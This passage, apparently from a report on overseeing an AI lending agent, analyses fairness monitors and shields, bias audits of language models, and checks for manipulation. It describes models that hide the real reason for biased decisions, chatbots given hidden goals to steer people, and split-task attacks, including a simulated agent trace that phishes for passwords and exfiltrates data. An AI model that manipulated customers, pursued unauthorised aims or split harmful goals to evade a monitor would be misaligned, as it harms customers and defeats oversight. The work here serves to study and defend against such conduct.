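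Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, separate what a monitor can count from what it has to estimate. A monitor can track the approval rate so far exactly by keeping a running average. It cannot determine the long-run rate without further assumptions, because an agent could behave one way for any number of decisions and then change permanently. It can estimate the agent's current tendency, with a margin of error. If each day's estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong, a monitor that runs forever will almost certainly be wrong at some point. A monitor that someone reads every day therefore needs a stronger guarantee, one that limits the chance that it is ever wrong.

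Chugg and colleagues provide such a guarantee with a test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary sceptic starts with £1 and bets that the agent favours one group. Each time the bank has one new decision from each group, the test multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ(a − b), where a and b are 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and λ is the share of her wealth that she stakes. With λ = 0.2 and true approval rates of 60% and 50%, the possibilities are:

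| Pair of decisions | Probability | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| A approved, B refused | 30% | 1.2 |
| A refused, B approved | 20% | 0.8 |
| Same decision for both | 50% | 1 |

If both groups had the same approval rate, gains and losses would be equally likely, and her average wealth would stay at £1. Because her wealth also never falls below zero, its chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, by Jean Ville's 1939 theorem. The bank can therefore check after every pair and raise the alarm when her wealth reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

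With the rates in the table, her wealth grows by about 1% per pair, so it takes about 300 pairs on average to reach £20. That is fewer than 390, but the comparison favors the method because 0.2 is the best stake for this gap, which the bank would not know. Chugg and colleagues' procedure starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each pair, so it will usually need more pairs. Their upper bound on the average number of pairs needed somewhat more than quadruples when the gap halves.

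The test still works if the agent starts out fair and changes later, for instance after a model update. The bank can also ignore gaps below a chosen tolerance. In experiments on credit defaults, census records and health insurance, Chugg and colleagues compared their method with ordinary tests repeated on successive batches. The ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms unless they were corrected for repeated testing, and the corrected versions were usually slower than the betting test.

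When an alarm comes after 300 pairs, the agent has already approved about 150 of the 300 applicants from group B, compared with 180 at group A's rate. About 30 people lost a loan because of the gap, but the test cannot identify them among the 150 refused applicants. It also cannot identify the cause of the gap. If group B has lower incomes, some of the difference may come from a criterion that the bank can defend.

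### Fairness shields

A fairness shield tries to prevent the gap rather than detect it afterwards. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) places it between the decision-maker and the applicant, where the bank has its gate. For each applicant, the shield receives the group, the recommended decision and a penalty for changing that decision. It counts how many people from each group have applied and how many it has approved. It can overturn any recommendation, and it has to keep the gap within the bound κ at the end of a fixed period, such as 100 applicants, while keeping the total penalty as low as possible.

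To find the best policy, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the period:

1. It gives every possible final set of counts a cost of zero if the gap is within the bound, and an infinite cost if it is not.
2. For each set of counts one applicant earlier, it considers every kind of applicant who might come next. It compares the cost of following the recommendation with the cost of overturning it, and keeps the cheaper option.
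3. It averages these costs according to how likely each kind of applicant is.
4. It repeats this for earlier and earlier counts until it reaches the start.

There are too many possible sequences of 100 applicants to check one by one, but demographic parity depends on only four counts, so the algorithm needs only a table of those. It took about one second for 100 applicants. If the bank misjudges which applicants are likely, the shield interferes with its decisions more than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

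Cano and colleagues tested shields on four public datasets, including one of German credit records. Without a shield, the models broke the bound on demographic parity in 44% of cases and the bound on equality of opportunity in 65%. With a shield, they never broke either. For demographic parity with a bound of 10 points, the shield reduced accuracy by at most about 9 percentage points, and usually by much less. For equality of opportunity between men and women in the German credit data, it reduced accuracy by more than 50 points. Enforcing equality of opportunity also requires finding out after each decision whether the applicant deserved approval, which a lender can't do for people it refused.

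The main objection is that a shield treats similar people differently. Suppose the bound is 10 points and one applicant remains out of 100. So far the bank has approved 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 24 of 49 from group B. The final gap depends on who comes next:

| Last applicant | Gap if approved | Gap if refused |
|---|---|---|
| From group A | 11.8 points | 9.8 points |
| From group B | 10.0 points | 12.0 points |

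The shield has to refuse the applicant if they are from group A and approve them if they are from group B, even if the rest of their file is identical. This is disparate treatment under the working definition above, and it also violates individual fairness. The shield could be defended as correcting an agent that already treated similar people differently, but the people who gain need not be the ones the agent treated unfairly. The harm is smaller if the shield overturns only borderline decisions, which it can do when the agent reports its confidence. The experiments, however, gave every change the same penalty, regardless of how confident the agent was.

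A guarantee that covers every possible order of applicants can also force strange decisions. Suppose the first 99 applicants are all from group A. If the 100th is from group B, group B's approval rate will be either 0% or 100%. To keep the two groups' rates within 10 percentage points of each other, the shield must already have approved at most 9 or at least 90 of the 99. Cano and colleagues expect such sequences to be rare.

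Keeping each period fair does not guarantee fairness over a longer time. Suppose that in one quarter the bank refuses everyone, 1 applicant from group A and 99 from group B. In the next it approves everyone, 99 from group A and 1 from group B. The gap in approval rates is zero in both quarters, but over the half-year the bank has approved 99% of group A and 1% of group B. To address this, one version of the shield recalculates its policy at the start of each period from all past counts. It met the bound in every test run.

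### Why fairness measures conflict

Even without a shield, the bank could not satisfy every group measure at once. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and 800 from group A but only 600 from group B would repay. The agent makes errors at the same rate in both groups, approving 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 540 |
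| Approved, would default | 40 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 62% |
| Defaults among approved | 5.3% | 12.9% |

The agent satisfies equality of opportunity but not demographic parity. Its approvals also predict repayment less reliably for group B, where approved borrowers default more than twice as often as those from group A.

The bank cannot fix this by tuning the agent. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of those people whom the agent approves, and v the share of approved borrowers who repay. Then the share of would-be defaulters whom the agent approves is

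p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

If the share of people who would repay differs between the groups, but the agent approves the same percentage of those people in each group and approved borrowers default at the same rate, then it must approve different percentages of would-be defaulters, unless no approved borrower defaults. For example, the agent could lower the default rate among group B's approved borrowers to 5.3%, matching group A's, while still approving 90% of the people in group B who would repay. It would then approve 7.5% of group B's would-be defaulters, compared with 20% of group A's.

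Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017 for predictions of criminal reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar one for risk scores in 2016. They showed that a score can mean the same thing in two groups and be equally accurate for both only if the predicted outcome is equally common in both or the predictions are perfect. Neither proof shows which measure to give up. A rule that "the agent must be fair" therefore gives a bank's gate nothing to check until the bank chooses a measure, even if the gate has a complete record of every decision.

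### Recent audits of language models

Most audits use the name-swap method, and their results differ. In Gao and colleagues' study, the only model from 2023 favoured White names. Each of the 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, possibly due to changes in training, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

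For loans, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found bias in the other direction. On average, several open models were less likely to approve minority applicants than White applicants with the same finances, or offered the minority applicants worse terms. The study's remedy reduced the average gap in loan terms between White and Black applicants by about a third. According to the study, lenders do not normally let a language model decide loans directly.

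Vohra and Ravikiran's September 2026 audit tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at once. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference after correction for multiple tests. This does not prove that the models are fair, because the audit could not rule out a penalty in loan applicant rankings about twice as large as the one an earlier study had reported.

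In the same audit, the models always ranked four candidates equal when they had identical qualifications but different names. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so this test can't show whether race affects their rankings. Asked later what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when qualifications also varied. In the rankings with varied qualifications, candidates gained about a tenth of a place from being listed first, which was at least comparable to any effect of race.

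Vohra and Ravikiran nearly produced a false finding in a side test with reworded instructions. Applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups of names had been attached to different applications. On the applications both groups shared, the difference almost disappeared. The bank's own records have the same problem, because its real applicants never come in matched pairs.

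An audit can also miss bias that appears only in the setting where the agent works. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias when they tested models on a simple hiring task with instructions not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With the same instructions, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates. The gap disappeared when three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it returned when they were told to select only the top 10% of candidates. So a bank can't rely on a test of the same model with a different prompt.

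### Whether stated reasons reveal the bias

The argument about single records would be much weaker if an agent's explanations showed when race had affected a decision, because the gate could then check them. Karvonen and Marks tested this with Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. They examined 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the demographic signal, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of them. They also searched three other models' explanations for relevant words and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of either.

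These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may give more faithful explanations. But résumés and loan files usually contain some acceptable reason for a refusal, so a model can cite that reason without mentioning the deciding factor. A judge that reads the explanation would then approve a biased refusal because the explanation is sensible.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal activity. They identified patterns that correspond to race and gender, and shifted them to a neutral midpoint during each decision. This usually reduced the gap to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the models inferred race from a university, although the patterns came from a separate, artificial dataset. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents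 a closed model cannot use it.

### Bias audits required by law

Audit laws also require checking for bias across many decisions. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to software that employers use to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must check the software every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary that includes each group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum for it.

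The law does not cover lending. The European Union's AI Act goes further, with ongoing monitoring planned for recruitment systems that it classes as high-risk. Bias claims can also go to court. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the tools were biased.

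Early compliance with the New York law looked poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found published audits from only 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. But the law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether their software is covered, so an employer with no published audit may be ignoring the law or may have concluded that it doesn't apply. These figures therefore don't show how many employers broke the law, and a job applicant can't tell whether a particular employer did.

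## Manipulation

Manipulation is harder for the bank to detect than a gap in approval rates. With enough decisions, the bank can measure the gap without knowing what any applicant was thinking. But it could store every letter its agent has sent and still not know whether one of them manipulated a customer, because that depends on her reasons for signing, which the letters don't contain.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

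Researchers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the existing definitions and found that they depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward during training. Suppose the bank trains its lending agent to maximise signed loans. The agent's message affects the customer's mood, her mood affects whether she signs, and her signature produces the reward. The agent therefore has an incentive to change her mood. It may never act on this incentive, for instance if its training was too short to learn that anxious customers sign more often.

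Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning towards an objective, whether or not the system is conscious. This definition distinguishes an agent that systematically frightens customers from one that did so once by chance, so establishing intent takes more than one message.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Asking her whether she is aware of this is unreliable, because people can be wrong about what influenced them and the question itself may prompt a "yes".

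To establish harm, someone has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The customer's earlier opinions are a poor baseline, because people also change for their own reasons and often benefit from being influenced. Any other baseline involves a value judgement about which changes count as natural.

Carroll and colleagues use awareness and consent to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A customer is persuaded if she knows that the bank is trying to influence her and accepts it. She is coerced if she knows but does not accept it, for example because the bank threatens to close her account unless she takes a loan. They treat deception, which gives someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, as a special case of manipulation. But manipulation can also consist entirely of true statements. In their example, someone tells another person about recent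 plane crashes to keep her from flying.

These distinctions are not sharp. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking appeal to emotion and may add no information, yet they do not seem clearly manipulative. Whether manipulation must be covert is also disputed. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal for defining the Act's terms, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* point out that the Act also covers some influence that people notice but cannot resist.

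### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in a significantly harmful way. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has several elements, and all of them must be present:

| Element | Evidence that would settle it | Does the gate have it? |
|---|---|---|
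| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | The message, the true facts, and how the agent chose its wording | In part |
| The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | For the objective, the agent's instructions, training and behaviour over many runs; for the effect, a comparison with similar people who did not meet the technique | The instructions at most |
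| An appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | What the customer understood, and her state of mind | No |
| A decision she would not otherwise have taken | What she would have done without the technique | No |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Her later finances and health, or the experience of similar customers | An estimate of the likelihood |

The technique is what the gate has the most evidence about. A program could check how long each image stays on screen, which would catch one of the European Commission's examples of a subliminal technique, an image flashed too quickly for the viewer to notice. A letter has no hidden content of this kind. The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative", but the Commission interprets it as designed or objectively aiming to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Nobody at the bank needs to have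 intended this, because an agent can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. A letter can therefore be manipulative even if the agent's instructions were harmless.

Harm is the easiest element to estimate beforehand, because it only has to be "reasonably likely". Recital 29 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts serious effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests as harm. The bank could look up how often borrowers with similar incomes and debts have defaulted. But a loan can be likely to end badly without any manipulation, and the European Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

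The ban applies to a whole system rather than a single letter, so a regulator can use complaints, internal tests and thousands of conversations as evidence. Most of that evidence does not exist when the agent proposes its first letter. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the distortion must go beyond lawful persuasion. A bank that blocked only what the Act bans would allow much manipulation that causes smaller harms.

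### Why the message alone does not settle it

The argument that a gate cannot detect manipulation from a message follows the same pattern as the one about single refusals:

1. Whether a message manipulates a customer depends on her state when she reads it and on what she would have chosen without it.
2. The gate's record contains neither of these facts.
3. So two customers can have identical records and receive identical messages, although the message manipulates only one of them, and no check on the record can tell the two cases apart.

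The first step is open to dispute. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates "process harm" from "outcome harm". On this account, an attempt to get around someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. "Don't tell your sister about this loan, she'd only talk you out of it" would then be manipulative whoever reads it, and the text would be good evidence of that. But the agent's purpose also matters on this account, and the record doesn't include that either. A failed attempt is also not enough for Article 5(1)(a), because the ban requires a changed decision.

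The second step is slightly too strong. The record may show that the customer has missed two payments, that she is writing at three in the morning, or that her husband has just died. These facts make it more likely that she is vulnerable, and a judge can take them into account, though it will sometimes be wrong. But nobody can observe what she would have chosen without the message, even afterwards. The bank can only estimate the message's average effect by comparing groups of customers.

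### "This offer ends tonight"

Suppose the lending agent is about to write "this offer ends tonight" to a customer. The gate can check this claim exactly by reading the offer's closing time from the bank's pricing system and comparing it with midnight in the customer's time zone. The bank has a legal reason to run this check, because the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices bans traders from falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time to rush the buyer.

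The check needs the right facts. If the agent can set closing times, it can make any deadline true. If the pricing system closes the offer at midnight and opens an identical one a minute later, the stated deadline is accurate, but the customer loses nothing by missing it. The bank could forbid the agent to repeat an expired offer to the same customer for thirty days, which the gate can enforce by keeping a list. But this would also block a second offer to someone who missed the first because she was in hospital.

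If the deadline is real, the message passes the check whether it reaches a customer who finds the reminder useful or one who is frightened about her rent and signs at once.

If the frightened customer had mentioned her rent, a judge could take that into account. It still could not tell whether the deadline changed her mind, because an expensive loan may be her best option. The bank could ban the sentence about the deadline, but then the other customer might forget the date and lose her offer. The bank could instead keep every offer open for at least seven days, which the gate can check exactly. This would give a frightened customer time to think, although she might not use it.

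The law also provides a remedy that doesn't depend on detecting manipulation. In the EU and the UK, most people who take out consumer credit can withdraw from the agreement within fourteen days. But they have to pay back the money, and the frightened customer may already have given it to her landlord.

### Notices, breaks and contact limits

Other proxies limit the circumstances in which manipulation can happen, such as a notice that the sender is an AI. The gate can check that the notice is there, and this check blocks few messages that anyone would want to send, though some customers may dismiss good advice because a machine wrote it. The notice doesn't tell the customer what the AI is trying to achieve. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that research has not found AI labels to make messages less persuasive.

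Break reminders come from rules for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. If the operator knows the user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user of this and suggest a break at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the lending agent.

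In its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services, China's internet regulator proposed a reminder for every user after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also ban "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service. Providers can enforce the two-hour reminder with a timer, but recognising an emotional trap requires judgement.

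A timer misses manipulation in short conversations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, the conversations that changed people's political opinions lasted a median of 14 minutes, so a typical one would have ended long before either reminder appeared. The timer also interrupts people using a long conversation well, such as someone drafting an appeal against an eviction.

Under a US federal rule in force since 2021, debt collectors are presumed to be harassing a person if they call more than seven times in seven days about one debt, or within seven days of a telephone conversation about it. A gate can enforce both limits by checking a log of calls. The rule mainly covers companies that collect other people's debts, but the bank could adopt the limits for its own agent.

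These limits don't prevent a cruel first call, and they don't cover texts or emails. They apply to each debt separately, so a person with three debts can get 21 calls in a week from one collector. They can also block a useful call. If the agent speaks to a borrower on Monday and finds her a cheaper repayment plan on Tuesday, it has to wait until the next Monday to call, unless she has agreed to an earlier call. The regulator added what Kaplow would call a rule but kept the standard behind it. The limits create only a presumption, so a borrower can still argue that six calls were harassment.

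Carroll and colleagues describe a proxy based on the person's own wishes. A social network could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. Before the agent says anything, the bank could use a web form to ask each customer for the largest monthly payment she wants to make. The gate would block any loan with a higher monthly payment. It would miss manipulation that kept the payment within the customer's limit, and it would block loans for customers who had changed their minds for good reasons.

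### Banned techniques and cue classifiers

The bank could also forbid particular techniques. A ban on false deadlines works well because the gate can compare the claim with a recorded fact. Bans on emotional techniques are harder to get right. A ban on appeals to fear would block "Your home may be repossessed if you do not keep up repayments on your mortgage", a warning that UK rules require. A list of banned techniques would also miss any influence that uses a technique not on it.

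To enforce such a list, the gate needs a classifier that recognises the techniques, but even people may find them hard to recognise. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently labelled 100 chatbot replies for manipulative tactics and the hidden aims behind them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, hardly better than chance. A gate that used this model as its classifier would block or allow letters almost at random.

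A better classifier may be possible. But it would protect customers only if the cues it finds are the ones that change their decisions.

### Whether manipulative cues predict changed choices

Akbulut and colleagues tested this in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements, and rated their view from 0 to 100. They then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. One version also had instructions to use manipulative cues, while the other had only the goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Instead of talking to the model, a control group read cards with similarly one-sided information.

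Afterwards, participants could back their view with money, for example by staking part of a bonus on their chosen investment. The funds, supplements and charities were fictional, and participants were told so at the end.

A judge model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version of the model instructed to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the version without those instructions. Both versions changed more minds about policy than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two.

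The results for the other subjects were mixed. With investments, the version instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening views that participants already held, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people switched sides or staked money. With supplements, the manipulative version made more people switch than the other version or the cards did. The study measured cues only in the policy conversations.

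Results for individual cues were also mixed. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged some other group or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations do not show what the cues caused. If the model used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, guilt would look ineffective even if it worked. The analysis also did not correct for the number of correlations tested.

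A filter that blocks appeals to fear and guilt might therefore do little to stop an agent from changing people's choices. Tests of a filter in one country may also not show how well it works in another, since results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested existing detection methods on conversations between a chatbot and 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Participants asked for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In most conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, which was harmful in some and beneficial in others. Shen and colleagues compared nine scores, taken from four earlier frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, with how far each person's belief moved.

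Eight of the nine scores showed no significant relation to the size of the change. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Language models that estimated the change directly reached correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but the best model's typical error was still about 20 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 22 from guessing the average change for everybody. The models also had the whole conversation, including replies that a gate would not yet have when the agent proposes a message.

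These experiments show that a cue classifier's rating of a text's language poorly predicts how the text affects the reader. They do not show that such classifiers fail to find manipulative language, because good advice also changes beliefs, so a changed belief does not prove manipulation.

### Persuasion by volume

Much of AI's persuasive power may not depend on manipulative techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with either AI models or human persuaders. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy before and after discussing it. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had researched the topics and could win up to £1,000.

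In another experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, while the debaters wrote about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the limit changed speed and length together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the claims.

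Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changed opinions as accurate ones, and people hardly noticed them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. If the lending agent misleads customers with false claims, the bank is unlikely to learn of it from their complaints.

This suggests another exact check, a limit on the length and speed of replies. In the experiment, the limited AI was still persuasive, but it moved opinions 4.2 points less than the unlimited one. The limit would also stop useful explanations, since a customer who asks how compound interest works needs more than fifty words. People in the experiment rated the limited AI about 12 points lower both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned.

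### Naming the tactic during the conversation

Smith and colleagues tried warning people instead of blocking messages. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief, such as that high-risk investments are generally worthwhile. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and labels then marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a label to see which phrase applied pressure, how it might influence them and what hidden aim it served.

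People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. This is a large effect for a measure that blocks nothing, but the warnings depended on labels that a bank could not easily get. Because classifiers had failed, Smith and colleagues had the chatbot choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed its choice.

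The bank could require its agent to declare its tactics in the same way. But the agent would write this declaration itself, so it would not be an attested field. An agent that manipulates without planning to, or that conceals its plan, would declare nothing.

Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the study does not show how people would respond to false warnings about an honest one. They might reject its sound advice just as readily. Participants who saw the warnings also lost more confidence than those who did not that AI assistants in general have users' interests at heart.

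Even with warnings on the screen, people challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. In about 40%, they continued without resisting. A check that relies on the customer to object would therefore miss most manipulation.

### Following customers over time

A judge that reads a whole conversation can catch many small pushes that look harmless one at a time. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation over several turns, instructs its judge to establish the user's stance, way of judging or emotional boundaries at the start, then assess how far these have shifted by the last turn. The judge may count a change as manipulation only if the user's way of understanding, sense of risk or reasoning has changed. But a customer who learns how interest works has also changed her sense of risk, so the judge still has to decide which changes are legitimate.

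The effects that matter most to the bank appear after the conversation. Suppose it sends an offer to 20,000 similar customers and randomly leaves "this offer ends tonight" out of half the letters. The deadline is real in both groups, and the letters without the sentence give the date in the terms. After three months, the results are:

| | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
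| Took the loan | 1,000 | 800 |
| Missed a payment | 80 | 40 |

The sentence produced about 200 extra loans and 40 extra customers with missed payments, differences too large to be plausibly due to chance. If it did not affect people who would have borrowed anyway, one in five of the extra borrowers missed a payment, compared with one in twenty of the others. The element "a decision not otherwise taken" requires comparing what customers did with and without the sentence, which could not be done by reading the letter.

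The experiment still does not identify the 200 among the 1,000 borrowers. It also does not prove manipulation, because some of the 200 may have just needed a reminder. The bank could ask borrowers a month later whether they are glad they took the loan, which Carroll and colleagues suggest as a way to assess influence. They warn that this still requires value judgements.

The bank should measure decisions as well as opinions. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. A borrower may likewise still be repaying a loan after her enthusiasm for it has faded.

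Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose the sentence affects only the 5% of customers who are in financial distress, and doubles their take-up from 8% to 16%. Overall take-up then rises from 8% to 8.4%. The bank would need about 74,000 customers in each group to detect this reliably, by the formula used earlier for approval rates. If it knew which customers were in distress, it would need only about 255 of them in each group.

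Identifying these customers would reduce their privacy, because the bank would have to record or infer things like illness, bereavement and gambling, and link them to private conversations and months of payments. EU law places special restrictions on health data. China's draft rules would create a similar problem for companion chatbots, since a provider would have to watch users closely to assess their emotions.

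The bank can limit the loss of privacy by asking for consent, deleting the data after a fixed period and giving its analysts only group totals. It should also block the lending agent from reading the file, because a list of customers who sign under pressure would be as useful to an agent looking for people to pressure as to a bank trying to protect them.

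## Goals pursued through individually innocent steps

To find every customer who has missed a payment this quarter, the lending agent runs the same query whether it plans to send them reminders or steer them towards the most expensive loan. When an agent writes a manipulative letter, a check can at least examine the harmful text before the letter is sent. The query itself harms nobody, and any harm depends on what the agent does next.

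Harmless steps can add up to harm in three ways. A user may break a request that the agent would refuse into smaller ones that it will accept. The agent may pursue an aim that nobody authorised, using only actions it has permission to take. Or, without any harmful aim, the agent may make a small mistake that later steps build on, and end up, for example, sending a private file to the wrong person.

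A supervisor has to look for different things depending on where the harm comes from. When a user splits a task into separate requests, the supervisor can read them together to see what she wants. An agent pursuing its own aim may leave no written record of it, and harm from accumulated mistakes involves no bad intention.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that his attestation gate would not stop an agent that divides a harmful goal into steps that each meet their requirements, even if the evidence for each step is good.

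### Split tasks and the harm window

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition of a split task, which they call a decomposition attack. A user with a harmful aim h divides it into requests q₁ to qₖ such that

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

The symbol ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". All the requests together accomplish h, and none does so alone.

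Under this definition, a single request can still accomplish some smaller harm. In one of the benchmark's simulated traces, the user wants a company's confidential financial data. The agent drafts an email that appears to come from the company's IT department, sends it to employees, collects the passwords they send back, logs in, and mails the data to an outsider. Sending the email is already fraud, though it doesn't accomplish the user's full aim.

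Pramod and colleagues therefore treat harm as an interval, the harm window, with three markers. E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. O is the first in which it commits to the user's full aim. O_exec is the first tool call at or after O, or O itself if no tool call follows. The window runs from E to O_exec. In the example, with messages numbered from 0, the markers fall as follows:

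| Message | What the agent does | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts the deceptive email | Before the window |
| 25 | Announces that it will send it | E, the window opens |
| 51 | Logs in with a stolen password | Inside |
| 67 | Announces that it will mail out the data | O |
| 68 | Mails out the data | O_exec, the window closes |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Too late |

An alarm at message 67 counts as timely, although by then the agent has stolen the passwords and broken into the company's system. The alarm would have to come at message 25 to prevent all the harm. This window is unusually long, at 44 messages, compared with a median of 10 for split tasks.

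A language model, Claude Opus 5, labelled the position of E in each trace. A model from another company labelled 40 of the traces and placed E at the same message in 27. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful traces, Claude found no action that was harmful in itself. These traces come closest to a goal pursued entirely through innocent steps, but the timing results exclude them because they have no window without an E.

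### The identical-prefix argument

The case of the late payers' list can be put as an argument:

1. Agents with different goals can produce the same prefix, that is, the same actions with the same results up to some moment.
2. When the gate decides on the next action, it has only the prefix and the proposal.
3. If both are the same for two agents, the gate must give them the same answer, or the same chance of approval if it decides partly at random.
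4. So at that step the gate cannot stop the agent with the forbidden goal without also stopping the other.

Ray's proof about payments that lack a confirmation uses the same idea, with two agents that differ only in what they will do later.

The first premise is only that the prefixes can be the same, and sometimes they differ. For example, an agent that plans to steer customers may also look up their other debts, which a reminder doesn't require. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for the list comes from an agent that will misuse it, and such agents look up other debts 20 times as often as the rest. A lookup then raises the chance of misuse from 0.1% to about 2%, but a gate that blocked every agent that made one would stop about 50 honest agents for every dishonest one.

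The second premise depends on what the bank records. The bank could also give the gate the agent's instructions, written reasoning and earlier test results. The argument would still apply to this larger record, but the extra information can help because two agents with different goals are less likely to have the same record.

The bank can also have a separate program fetch the list and send the reminders. The lending agent then never needs the list, so the gate can block any request the agent makes for it without having to determine the agent's goal.

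### Blocking the last step

One objection is that the gate can work without information about the goal. If every step before the last is harmless, the gate can allow those steps and block the one that completes the harm.

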